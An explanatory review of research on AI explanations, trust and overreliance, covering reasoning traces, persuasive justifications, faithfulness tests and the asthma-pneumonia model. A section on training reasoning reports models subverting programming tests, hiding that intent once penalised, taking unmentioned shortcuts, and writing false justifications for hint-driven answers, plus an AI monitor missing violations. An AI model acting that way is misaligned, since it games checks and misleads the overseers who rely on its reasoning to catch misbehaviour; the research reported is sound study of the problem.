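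*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* draws the same distinction in its account of when it is rational to delegate decisions to an AI. It weighs how far the AI's values differ from the user's against how accurate the AI's beliefs are and what actions it can take. An AI could share the medic's values perfectly and still kill patients by misjudging who needs blood. Delegating every problem to an AI would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its beliefs, and the paper argues that these conditions are rarely met.

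The distinction also affects what counts as bias. Doctors who trust an X-ray model because an inaccurate saliency map looks right are making a mistake about evidence, but someone who distrusts a moral verdict because it rests on values they reject isn't necessarily making a mistake. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* makes the similar point that trusting an AI's verdicts more when they fit one's beliefs is not necessarily bias.

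But an AI that shares a user's values is right only by that user's standards. A medic who favours her own unit may trust an AI that does the same, but a patient from outside the unit who needs the blood has no reason to. Medics themselves treat only some priorities as a matter of taste. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership often refused to delegate to colleagues who favoured patients from their own group.

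### Advice from an AI that thinks differently

On questions of fact, an AI that reasons exactly like its user makes the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. An AI that errs on the same 20 will never disagree with her, so it can't alert her to any of them. An equally accurate AI whose errors are unrelated to hers will be right on about 16 of those 20. It will also be wrong on about 16 of the 80 she got right, so she would have to recheck about 32 cases to work out who was right in each.

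An AI's disagreement with someone only helps if she takes it seriously. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, ran experiments with 901 people using decision aids whose errors resembled human errors to different degrees. People saw the more human-like aids as more useful, accurate and predictable. They were also more likely to accept advice that contradicted them when it came from a more similar aid. But the less similar aids contradicted people more often, and so had more influence on their decisions overall.

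An invented example shows how both can be true. If someone disagrees with a similar aid on 10 of 100 cases and switches to its answer half the time, they change five decisions. If they disagree with a dissimilar aid on 40 and switch only 30 percent of the time, they change twelve.

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, found the same pattern when people decided who should get a kidney. An AI with dissimilar values changed more decisions overall, although people were more willing to switch when a similar AI disagreed with them. The dissimilar AI's extra influence is more worrying here than it would be in a diagnosis. It might have pointed out something people had overlooked, but it might also have led them to decisions their own values don't support.

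Keswani and colleagues answer the objection that their AI would repeat its user's mistakes by saying it should reason as the user would with enough time and information. It could then disagree with a tired doctor and still be faithful to how she wants to decide. But it is hard to find out how a user wants to decide. In their example, a hiring manager says he values a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They would have the AI show him the conflict and ask whether to change the model or his decisions. This seems sensible for values but helps less with facts, because a doctor with unlimited time might still hold a false belief about what a collapsed lung looks like.

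Clinicians compare an AI's reasons with their own on factual questions too. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The participants had tried a prototype meant to show a patient's risk of viral failure (when treatment stops controlling the virus) and a LIME explanation of the features behind the prediction. They used familiar clinical indicators to interpret the AI's predictions, but said that patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessments of risk. Their trust in the AI was conditional and developed over time.

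This kind of mismatch can be useful evidence. If a patient has just lost her home and her records don't show it, a social worker who objects that the AI ignored her housing has information the AI lacks. But the objection could be mistaken if the records include missed appointments that already reflect her difficulties and the AI uses them. The interviews can't show which is more common, because the prototype used three example patients with illustrative risk levels instead of live predictions. A clinic could find out by recording clinicians' objections and comparing them with the patients' later blood tests.

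## Language models that show their reasoning

The HIV clinicians could compare a chart of the AI's features with what they knew about a patient, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually get sentences instead. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) contrasts written explanations with highlighting. Highlighting can only point to parts of the input, so readers have to work out why those parts mattered. A written explanation can add facts, connect distant parts of the input and argue for a conclusion. If the AI relied on the fence to identify the gardener's suspected poison ivy, shading on the fence would alert the gardener, but a written explanation could describe the leaflets in convincing detail and never mention the fence.

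Users of language models see three main kinds of written explanation:

- A reasoning trace is the text that a "reasoning model" writes before its answer, often with false starts and checks.
- A summary is a shorter, tidier version of the trace. Most leading companies show users this rather than the trace itself.
- A justification is a post hoc explanation in prose. A model receives a question and an answer, and writes an argument for the answer.

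The trace has the strongest case for being faithful, because the model writes it before answering and the steps can affect the answer, though other things can too. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. According to a news report in Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

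Exame also describes a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who point out that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. An explanation that leaves out one influence may still describe others accurately, but a reader can't tell from the text which influences are missing.

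### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested all three kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, so they showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, chosen so that four answers were right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

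They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Three others each saw the answer with one addition, either R1's trace, a summary of the trace or a one-sided justification. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer. In the table, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

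| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% |

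(Another table in the paper gives recall and precision figures that differ from these by up to 1.4 points.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The one-sided justification comes closest to this description. People who saw it had an acceptance rate 13.6 points higher for right answers and 3.8 points higher for wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Since the increase was larger for right answers, even this justification seems to have carried some information.

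The description doesn't fit the trace, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones. Subtracting the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of right answers accepted gives a rough measure of how well people told them apart. The difference was 6 points with no explanation, 15 with the summary, 16 with the justification, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided arguments.

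By the paper's own figures, the two-sided arguments and the summary each led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, though the summary had a smaller effect. Yet the paper says that only the two-sided arguments did both.

### What "false trust" measures

Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong (100 percent minus precision). It was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write that traces and justifications significantly increased it. They attribute that group's result to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other four groups had equally limited knowledge and lower false trust.

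False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even as people accept more wrong answers. Suppose a group judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Without an explanation, they would accept about 60 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so false trust would be 47 percent (54 of 114). With the justification, they would accept 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones, and false trust would fall to 44 percent (58 of 132). But people who act on every answer they accept would make four more mistakes. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that people accept, measures this harm better, since it rises from 54 to 58 percent.

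The sample was too small to settle most of these comparisons. The percentages are consistent with the no-explanation group and the two-sided-argument group each having judged 96 right and 96 wrong answers. The no-explanation group accepted 52 of the wrong answers and the two-sided-argument group accepted 45. Even if the judgements were independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten. The evidence is stronger for the trace's effect on right answers, where a gap of the size found would appear by chance about three times in a hundred, before adjusting for the number of comparisons and for each person judging several answers.

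### Helpful explanations and right answers

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided justifications and 56.5 percent of the traces. Participants were most satisfied with the explanations least connected to how the model had worked. R1 wrote the traces while working out its answers, but the justifications were written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which played no part in producing the answers.

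Participants accepted 87 percent of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36 percent of the others. The paper's figures imply that about 55 percent of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44 percent of the others. Finding a trace helpful was therefore only slight evidence that the answer was right, and people who used it as a guide gave it far too much weight. Accepting or rejecting an answer may also have influenced how participants rated its trace, since someone who has just rejected an answer has less reason to call its explanation helpful.

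### Arguments for and against an answer

Two-sided arguments are the most promising remedy in the study. People who saw them accepted the same share of answers overall as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right answers by 6, compared with the one-sided justification.

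It's unclear why arguments for and against an answer would help. The researchers asked DeepSeek V3 for reasons why each answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, without telling it whether the answer was correct. In one example, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as misusing a symmetry rule, without showing that R1 had made any of them. Perhaps the arguments against were more specific when there was a real error to find. They may also have reminded people that a fluent argument can be wrong.

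Whether two-sided arguments are better than a trace depends on how often the model is right. In this study, half the answers were wrong, and people judged answers correctly about 60 percent of the time with either format. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. With traces, they would accept 66 more right answers than with two-sided arguments, but only 7 more wrong ones. Two-sided arguments would still be better if acting on a wrong answer did roughly ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These numbers are only illustrative, because real users would probably also trust the model more if they knew it was usually right.

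### When the user knows something the AI does not

Participants in the exam study had little knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people information that the AI lacked, and told them so. Their 752 participants decided whether to hire imaginary candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right decisions, with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 on the three ratings, so personality fit, the rating the AI lacked, was the most important.

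For the first 20 candidates, participants didn't see this rating either. They saw it for the next 20, after practising on the same ten past decisions with the rating filled in. For every candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking, some saw one line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others saw three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion.

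| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when neither saw personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only the participant saw it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from seeing it | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Agreement with the AI fell by 9 to 11 points once people could see personality fit, the most important feature, which the AI's reasoning could not take into account. But people who saw the reasoning still agreed with the AI about four points more often than people who didn't. Three lines of reasoning had no more effect than one, so its length doesn't seem to be what persuaded people.

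Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. Their evidence is that accuracy improved less among people who saw the reasoning. However, the reasoning had modestly raised accuracy for the first 20 candidates, when the AI was the better judge, so part of the smaller improvement may come from a higher starting point rather than worse decisions later. The rise in agreement with the AI is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two rounds. But this measure combines agreement with right and wrong recommendations, so it can't show how much of the rise was overreliance.

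### Quotations, shared words and understanding

Hardly anyone has studied which properties of a written explanation persuade people, or whether those properties indicate a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined both questions in two trivia tournaments, in which 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. In the part of the game where explanations mattered, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and decided on a final answer.

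The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length, whether it contained quotation marks and how many of its words also appeared in the question. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated eight of these features, which are harder to count. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the players chose.

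Quotation marks predicted the players' choices 70 percent of the time, similarity of meaning between the explanation and the question 66 percent, and the share of words in common 63 percent. These features predicted poorly whether the answer was right. The best predictor of that was GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 percent), followed by its rating of how coherent the reasoning was (72 percent). Neither rating predicted well which explanation the players chose.

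Quotations and shared words are probably the closest equivalent in prose to shading in the right place. They show players that the explanation deals with the same clues they noticed, although an AI can repeat a clue without understanding what it points to.

GPT-4o rated whether each explanation cited specific clues as evidence for the answer, and this rating predicted both right answers and players' choices. In one game, an AI agreed with a team's answer with 95 percent confidence, while the other AI gave a different answer with 80 percent confidence. A player trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the question itself, and the team switched and was right. So an AI's attention to the features that users consider important can be a useful sign if the explanation connects those features to the answer.

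The contrast between what persuades people and what predicts accuracy is probably less sharp than it looks from the percentages. The AIs were right about 59 percent of the time, so unless the researchers balanced the sample, always guessing that the AI was right would score 59 percent. For choices between two explanations, guessing scores 50 percent. Quotation marks therefore improved on guessing by about 20 points, and GPT-4o's best rating by about 17. GPT-4o may also have known many of the trivia answers. If it gave higher marks for "understanding" to explanations that led to answers it believed were right, its ratings partly reflected its own beliefs about the answers, which the players couldn't see.

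The study was also observational. An AI that quoted the question may have had a better reputation among the teams or given answers that sounded more plausible, so the quotations may not have caused the choices. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the players' stated reasons. Excluding cases where a team adopted an answer that both AIs shared, players relied on their own knowledge in 75 percent of the decisions and on an explanation in only 10 percent. Of the roughly 30 decisions based on an explanation, 83 percent were right. Players may not always have known what influenced them, but explanations don't seem to have determined most decisions.

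Agreement on the answer had a much larger effect. Teams that started with a wrong answer kept it only 3.9 percent of the time when an AI offered the right one. But in the 31 cases where one AI offered the right answer and the other repeated the team's mistake, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. Teams still used their AIs well overall, with 81.7 percent of their final answers right, compared with 42.8 percent of their first answers.

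### Putting the evidence beside the explanation

People can easily check an AI's quote from a trivia question because the question is on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave people a similar way to check an AI fact-checker. The 208 participants saw eight claims with the AI's verdict on each, its certainty, and two documents it had used, which they could click to open. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research.

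One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as conflicts between the documents. A third saw only the verdict and the certainty score restated in words.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
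| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. But they did affect how much people read. Most people without an explanation opened every document, while only a little over half of those with one did. The people who read less did not make detectably worse decisions, so the explanations may have been adequate summaries. Reading less would be more worrying if the explanations had misreported the documents.

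Participants said they based their decisions on the documents more often than on any other source, including the explanations. Some used the two together, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". A written explanation is easier to judge when the reader can compare it with something besides their own expectations. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing. Retrieved passages were a safer aid in that study. Warren and colleagues' participants had both documents and explanations, which may be why the explanations did so little harm.

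People who reported more trust in the AI on a questionnaire relied more on its explanations and less on the documents, though both correlations were modest (0.26 and −0.29). Distrust may have led people to check the documents, or errors they found by checking may have led them to distrust the AI. The paper appears to contain a mistake in its correlations between trust and use of the AI's verdicts. The correlation is 0.43 across all participants but negative within each of the three groups, which can't be right if, as the paper also reports, the groups did not differ detectably in either measure.

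The two options also make it hard to compare these results with those of the exam study, because choosing to do more research is not the same as rejecting a verdict. Choosing more research also had no downside for participants, so a busy fact-checker might accept more wrong verdicts than they did.

### Training a model to give acceptable reasons

If people distrust a model because of its written reasons, its developer can change the reasons without changing what the model does. Lai and colleagues did this by greying out highlighted words. Training a language model to write different reasons is harder to control, because the training also affects what the model does.

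OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that some models cheated on programming tasks by subverting the tests meant to check their work. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. When OpenAI penalised models for writing such thoughts, they hid their intent, but most of the misbehaviour continued.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar result from a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are actions that get around a task, rather than misleading features in the input. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great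 improvement and might have trusted it more, even though the reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training a model on users' opinions of its explanations could create a milder form of the same problem. Palod and colleagues suspect that justifications are so persuasive partly because developers train language models to write responses that people like. In their study, participants found 83 percent of the one-sided justifications helpful, compared with 72 percent of the two-sided arguments. Training a model to get the highest ratings would therefore favour one-sided justifications, even though people who saw them accepted the most wrong answers.

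Replacing the human reader with another AI doesn't necessarily solve this. Exame reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions in a simulation for violations. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the checker did worse. Two models from the same company may also overlook the same things. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped a checker find problems it had missed when it saw only the actions.

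## When agreement with human judgement is evidence that a model is right

When a model is trained to give reasons that people find acceptable, those reasons become weaker evidence that the model is right. How much weaker depends on how often unreliable models also give acceptable reasons.

### What a match is worth

Suppose that 70 of every 100 models are reliable, and that the explanations for 80 percent of the reliable models show the features their users consider important. If the same is true of 60 percent of the unreliable models, then 56 reliable models and 18 unreliable ones match their users' judgement. Someone who sees a match should then be 76 percent confident that the model is reliable (56 of 74), only slightly more than the initial 70 percent. If only 20 percent of the unreliable models matched, 56 reliable models and 6 unreliable ones would match, and confidence should rise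 to 90 percent (56 of 62).

| Unreliable models that match | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, developers have designed the explanations to please users, so explanations from reliable and unreliable models match human judgement equally often. Neither a match nor a mismatch is then evidence of whether the model is reliable.

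The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of reliable models that match ÷ share of unreliable models that match)

Here the odds start at 7 to 3. Multiplying by 80/60 gives 28 to 9, or 76 percent.

When 60 percent of unreliable models match, a mismatch lowers confidence by 16 points, but a match raises it by only 6. Most models match in that case, so the user would already expect a match. The students who judged cats and dogs responded roughly this way, since only the senseless boxes detectably changed their estimates.

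### What has to hold for a match to count

A match is good evidence only if reliable models match more often than unreliable ones, which requires three things:

- The explanation is faithful.
- The user is right about which features matter.
- Nobody has selected or trained the explanation to match.

Unfaithful explanations weaken the evidence because they can look the same whatever the model does. Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and these match human judgement for 80 percent of reliable models and 20 percent of unreliable ones. The other half show familiar features 80 percent of the time, whether or not the model is reliable. Overall, explanations then match for 80 percent of reliable models and 50 percent of unreliable ones, so a match gives 79 percent confidence that a model is reliable, instead of the 90 percent it would give if all explanations were faithful.

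A user with mistaken ideas can be worse off than one who ignores the explanation. Poison ivy leaves can be shiny or dull, but a gardener who thinks they are always shiny will feel reassured by an app that relies on shine. If 80 percent of bad apps rely on shine and only 20 percent of good ones do, learning that the app relies on it should lower the gardener's confidence that the app is good from 70 to 37 percent. Users also have to know what a feature stands for, since a person's college can be a proxy for their gender. Questions of value are different because the user's priorities partly define the right answer.

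Choosing which explanation to show can weaken the evidence, even if nobody alters the model or any single explanation. Suppose a company tries three explanation methods and publishes the explanation that looks best. If each method independently matches human judgement for 80 percent of reliable models and 20 percent of unreliable ones, at least one of the three will match for 99 percent of reliable models and 49 percent of unreliable ones. A user who sees a match can then be 83 percent confident that the model is reliable. With ten methods, that falls to 72 percent, barely above the user's initial confidence. Practitioners who choose between conflicting explanations by intuition, as many did in the study by Krishna and colleagues, weaken their own evidence in the same way.

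### When training for a match improves the model

The melanoma classifier's developers taught it to use dermatologists' features because they wanted a better model, and training on experts' features can still produce one. Training on outlines of collapsed lungs, for example, probably helped make Rueckel and colleagues' X-ray algorithm less dependent on chest tubes.

*Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues against making an AI's explanations match people's, but a 2024 revision accepts that training a model to produce matching explanations can help. If the method of producing explanations is fixed, this training has to change the model, which learns features more like those people use and may make fewer mistakes as a result. Adjusting only the explanation method makes the explanations look better without changing the model's answers.

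Suppose that training on experts' features raises the number of reliable models from 70 in 100 to 85, and makes every model's explanation match those features. Users who know about the training should then be 85 percent confident in a model before they see its explanation. Seeing a match should not make them more confident, because the 15 unreliable models match too. To find out whether the training worked, developers have to test the model where the shortcut fails, such as on X-rays without tubes. If saliency maps are unfaithful, penalizing them could also teach a network to produce better maps while still using the shortcut. The benefit is not guaranteed either, since the melanoma team's later classifier showed no clear advantage over an ordinary network at a new clinic.

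### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

A feature can predict an outcome accurately and still be a bad basis for a decision. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system, whose rules people could read, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

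The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would remove the treatment that had made it true. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die when they go to intensive care and 20 in 100 would die at home. (These two numbers are invented; about 11 in 100 of all patients in the data died.) A model that learned from the records would correctly rate asthma patients as low-risk, and sending them home because of that rating would quadruple their deaths.

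The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared low-risk because they had received aggressive treatment. The researchers decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing the weight for asthma.

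Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect, delete or redraw. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

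Doctors who saw asthma among the features that lowered risk would rightly object. But treatment can also distort the risk a model associates with familiar features. The model's graph for age jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though they say the jump could also be an artefact of the model. An explanation that only listed age as important would match what doctors expect and give them no reason to look further.

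Whether the model needs fixing depends on its purpose. In the lecture *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under current care, while a doctor wants to know what would happen if that care changed. Caruana also recommends keeping suspect features during training and editing them afterwards. If developers removed asthma first, related features such as wheezing could absorb the same pattern and make it harder to find.

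In the arithmetic above, "reliable" has to mean reliable for a particular decision. High accuracy on held-out records is not enough, because a model scores better on those records if it learns that asthma patients rarely die.

### Why "problems" can be a good sign

People also reject features that work well. In Amazon product reviews, the word "problems" tends to come from happy customers, who write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" tends to come from unhappy ones, because few people mention that a product fits.

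In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained classifiers on reviews of five kinds of products. They picked out words that looked neutral or misleading even though removing any one of them significantly reduced the classifiers' performance. Each of 300 participants then judged four of these words, saying whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence.

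The 50 people who got no help did no better than chance, getting the first question right half the time and both questions right a quarter of the time. Anyone who graded explanations by how well they matched these people's opinions would have marked down a faithful explanation of a good classifier.

The other participants, in five groups of 50, had one or two aids. A pie chart showed what share of the reviews containing the word were positive. Other aids showed examples of positive and negative reviews, or common phrases from them. People who had only the pie chart answered more questions correctly, but the chart nearly gives away the answer to the first question. They did not trust the system significantly more, and they were no better at describing situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. People who had the chart together with examples or phrases answered more accurately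 and also reported more trust. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept superficially that a model is doing the right thing.

Every word in the study was a good predictor, so it can't show whether these aids help people tell sound features from unsound ones. A pie chart of pneumonia patients would have shown that those with asthma died less often, which would have supported the dangerous rule. Users need to know why a feature predicts the outcome to help them judge where it will stop working. For instance, "minutes" is a good sign in reviews of car products ("5 minutes to install") but a bad one in reviews of pet products, where it usually describes how soon something broke.

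Qu and colleagues also found that a language model could predict people's intuitions. Its estimates of whether each of 600 words sounded positive correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgements. Designers could use such estimates to find features that need more explanation, or features to hide.

### Whether to grade explanations by their overlap with people's

Researchers often grade an explanation method by how much its explanations overlap with features that people have marked as important. Jin and colleagues report that 68 of 181 papers in an earlier review did this. That review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), warns against treating a convincing explanation as a correct one. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out that when an explanation looks odd, either the model or the explanation method may be at fault.

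Jin and colleagues want researchers to stop using overlap as a goal. They argue that changing the explanation method doesn't correct the model's wrong answers, so a method with higher overlap gives convincing reasons for more of them. They tested 16 explanation methods on models that graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Methods with higher average overlap produced more misleading explanations, meaning high-overlap explanations for answers that were probably wrong.

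That result is almost inevitable, since a method that raises overlap everywhere also raises it for wrong answers. This would matter less if overlap rose much more for right answers, but the evidence on that is mixed. In two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in overlap between right and wrong predictions. In another of their studies, also on brain tumours, overlap correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. So overlap is probably only weak evidence that an answer is right.

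Doctors seem more likely to accept an AI's answer when its explanation matches their own judgement. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours, saw an AI's answer with a heat map, and then made a final decision. The doctors rated how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The ratings averaged 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, the researchers conclude that convincing maps made doctors more likely to agree with the AI. But they do not report adjusting for whether a doctor had already reached the AI's answer alone, and people who already agree with an answer may find its map more convincing.

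Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of cases and a doctor on 70 percent, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor accepts 60 percent of the AI's answers, at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, the pair will be right 76 percent of the time (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70), which is worse than the AI alone. If convincing explanations came mostly with right answers, the doctor might accept 90 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones, and the pair would be right 89 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore propose grading explanation methods by how strongly overlap goes with correct answers, rather than by overlap itself.

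Other papers defend explanations that match what people expect. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must fit human intuition to be understandable, and must be understandable to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps agreement with human expectations as a criterion because this agreement makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

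Jin and colleagues agree that people find familiar reasons easier to follow, but they attribute much of the difficulty with unfamiliar ones to the format of the explanation. A heat map shows doctors which region matters but not why, so they must already know the reason, whereas a written explanation could include it. In the product-review study, many people could make sense of an odd word once they saw the phrases it came from, which supports this view.

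*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) separates whether an explanation makes sense to users from whether it is faithful, factually true and valid in its field. The users it studied never asked how the algorithm worked, and it concludes that explanations faithful to the algorithm answer the wrong question. But people who don't care how an algorithm works may still want to know when it will fail, and an explanation that ignores how it works is unlikely to help.

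Replacing overlap with a test of faithfulness is harder than it sounds. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on detecting hate speech, reports both kinds of score, and one of its overlap measures treats people's annotations as graded rather than all-or-nothing. It tests faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words and, separately, by keeping only those words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the second test, called sufficiency, as

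sufficiency = s(x) − s(x^R)

where s(x) is the classifier's score for the whole text and s(x^R) is its score for the highlighted words alone. Lower values are better. If a message scores 0.90 and its highlighted words score 0.85, the sufficiency is 0.05.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a message contains two insults, either of which is enough for the classifier to label it hateful, and the explanation highlights one. The explanation passes the first test because keeping only that insult preserves the score, but it fails the second because deleting the insult leaves the other one, which also preserves the score. Sun calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because different tests make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

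Haufe and colleagues (2024) criticise both sides in *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness*. They object that popular faithfulness tests give high scores to explanations that highlight features unrelated to the outcome. Such features can still improve a model's predictions. For example, if a clinic weighs patients in their clothes, the weight of the clothes is unrelated to their health, but a model can subtract it to estimate body weight more accurately. A developer checking the model would want the explanation to include the clothes, but including them could mislead a scientist looking for causes of disease. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the purpose of an explanation first, then test methods on data for which they know the right explanation.

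Afroogh and colleagues would put less effort into explaining models to build trust and more into having experts check model outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Where outcomes are known quickly, such checks are probably better evidence than any explanation. But the asthma rule agreed with the recorded outcomes, and the researchers caught it because they could read it and knew enough medicine to find it strange.
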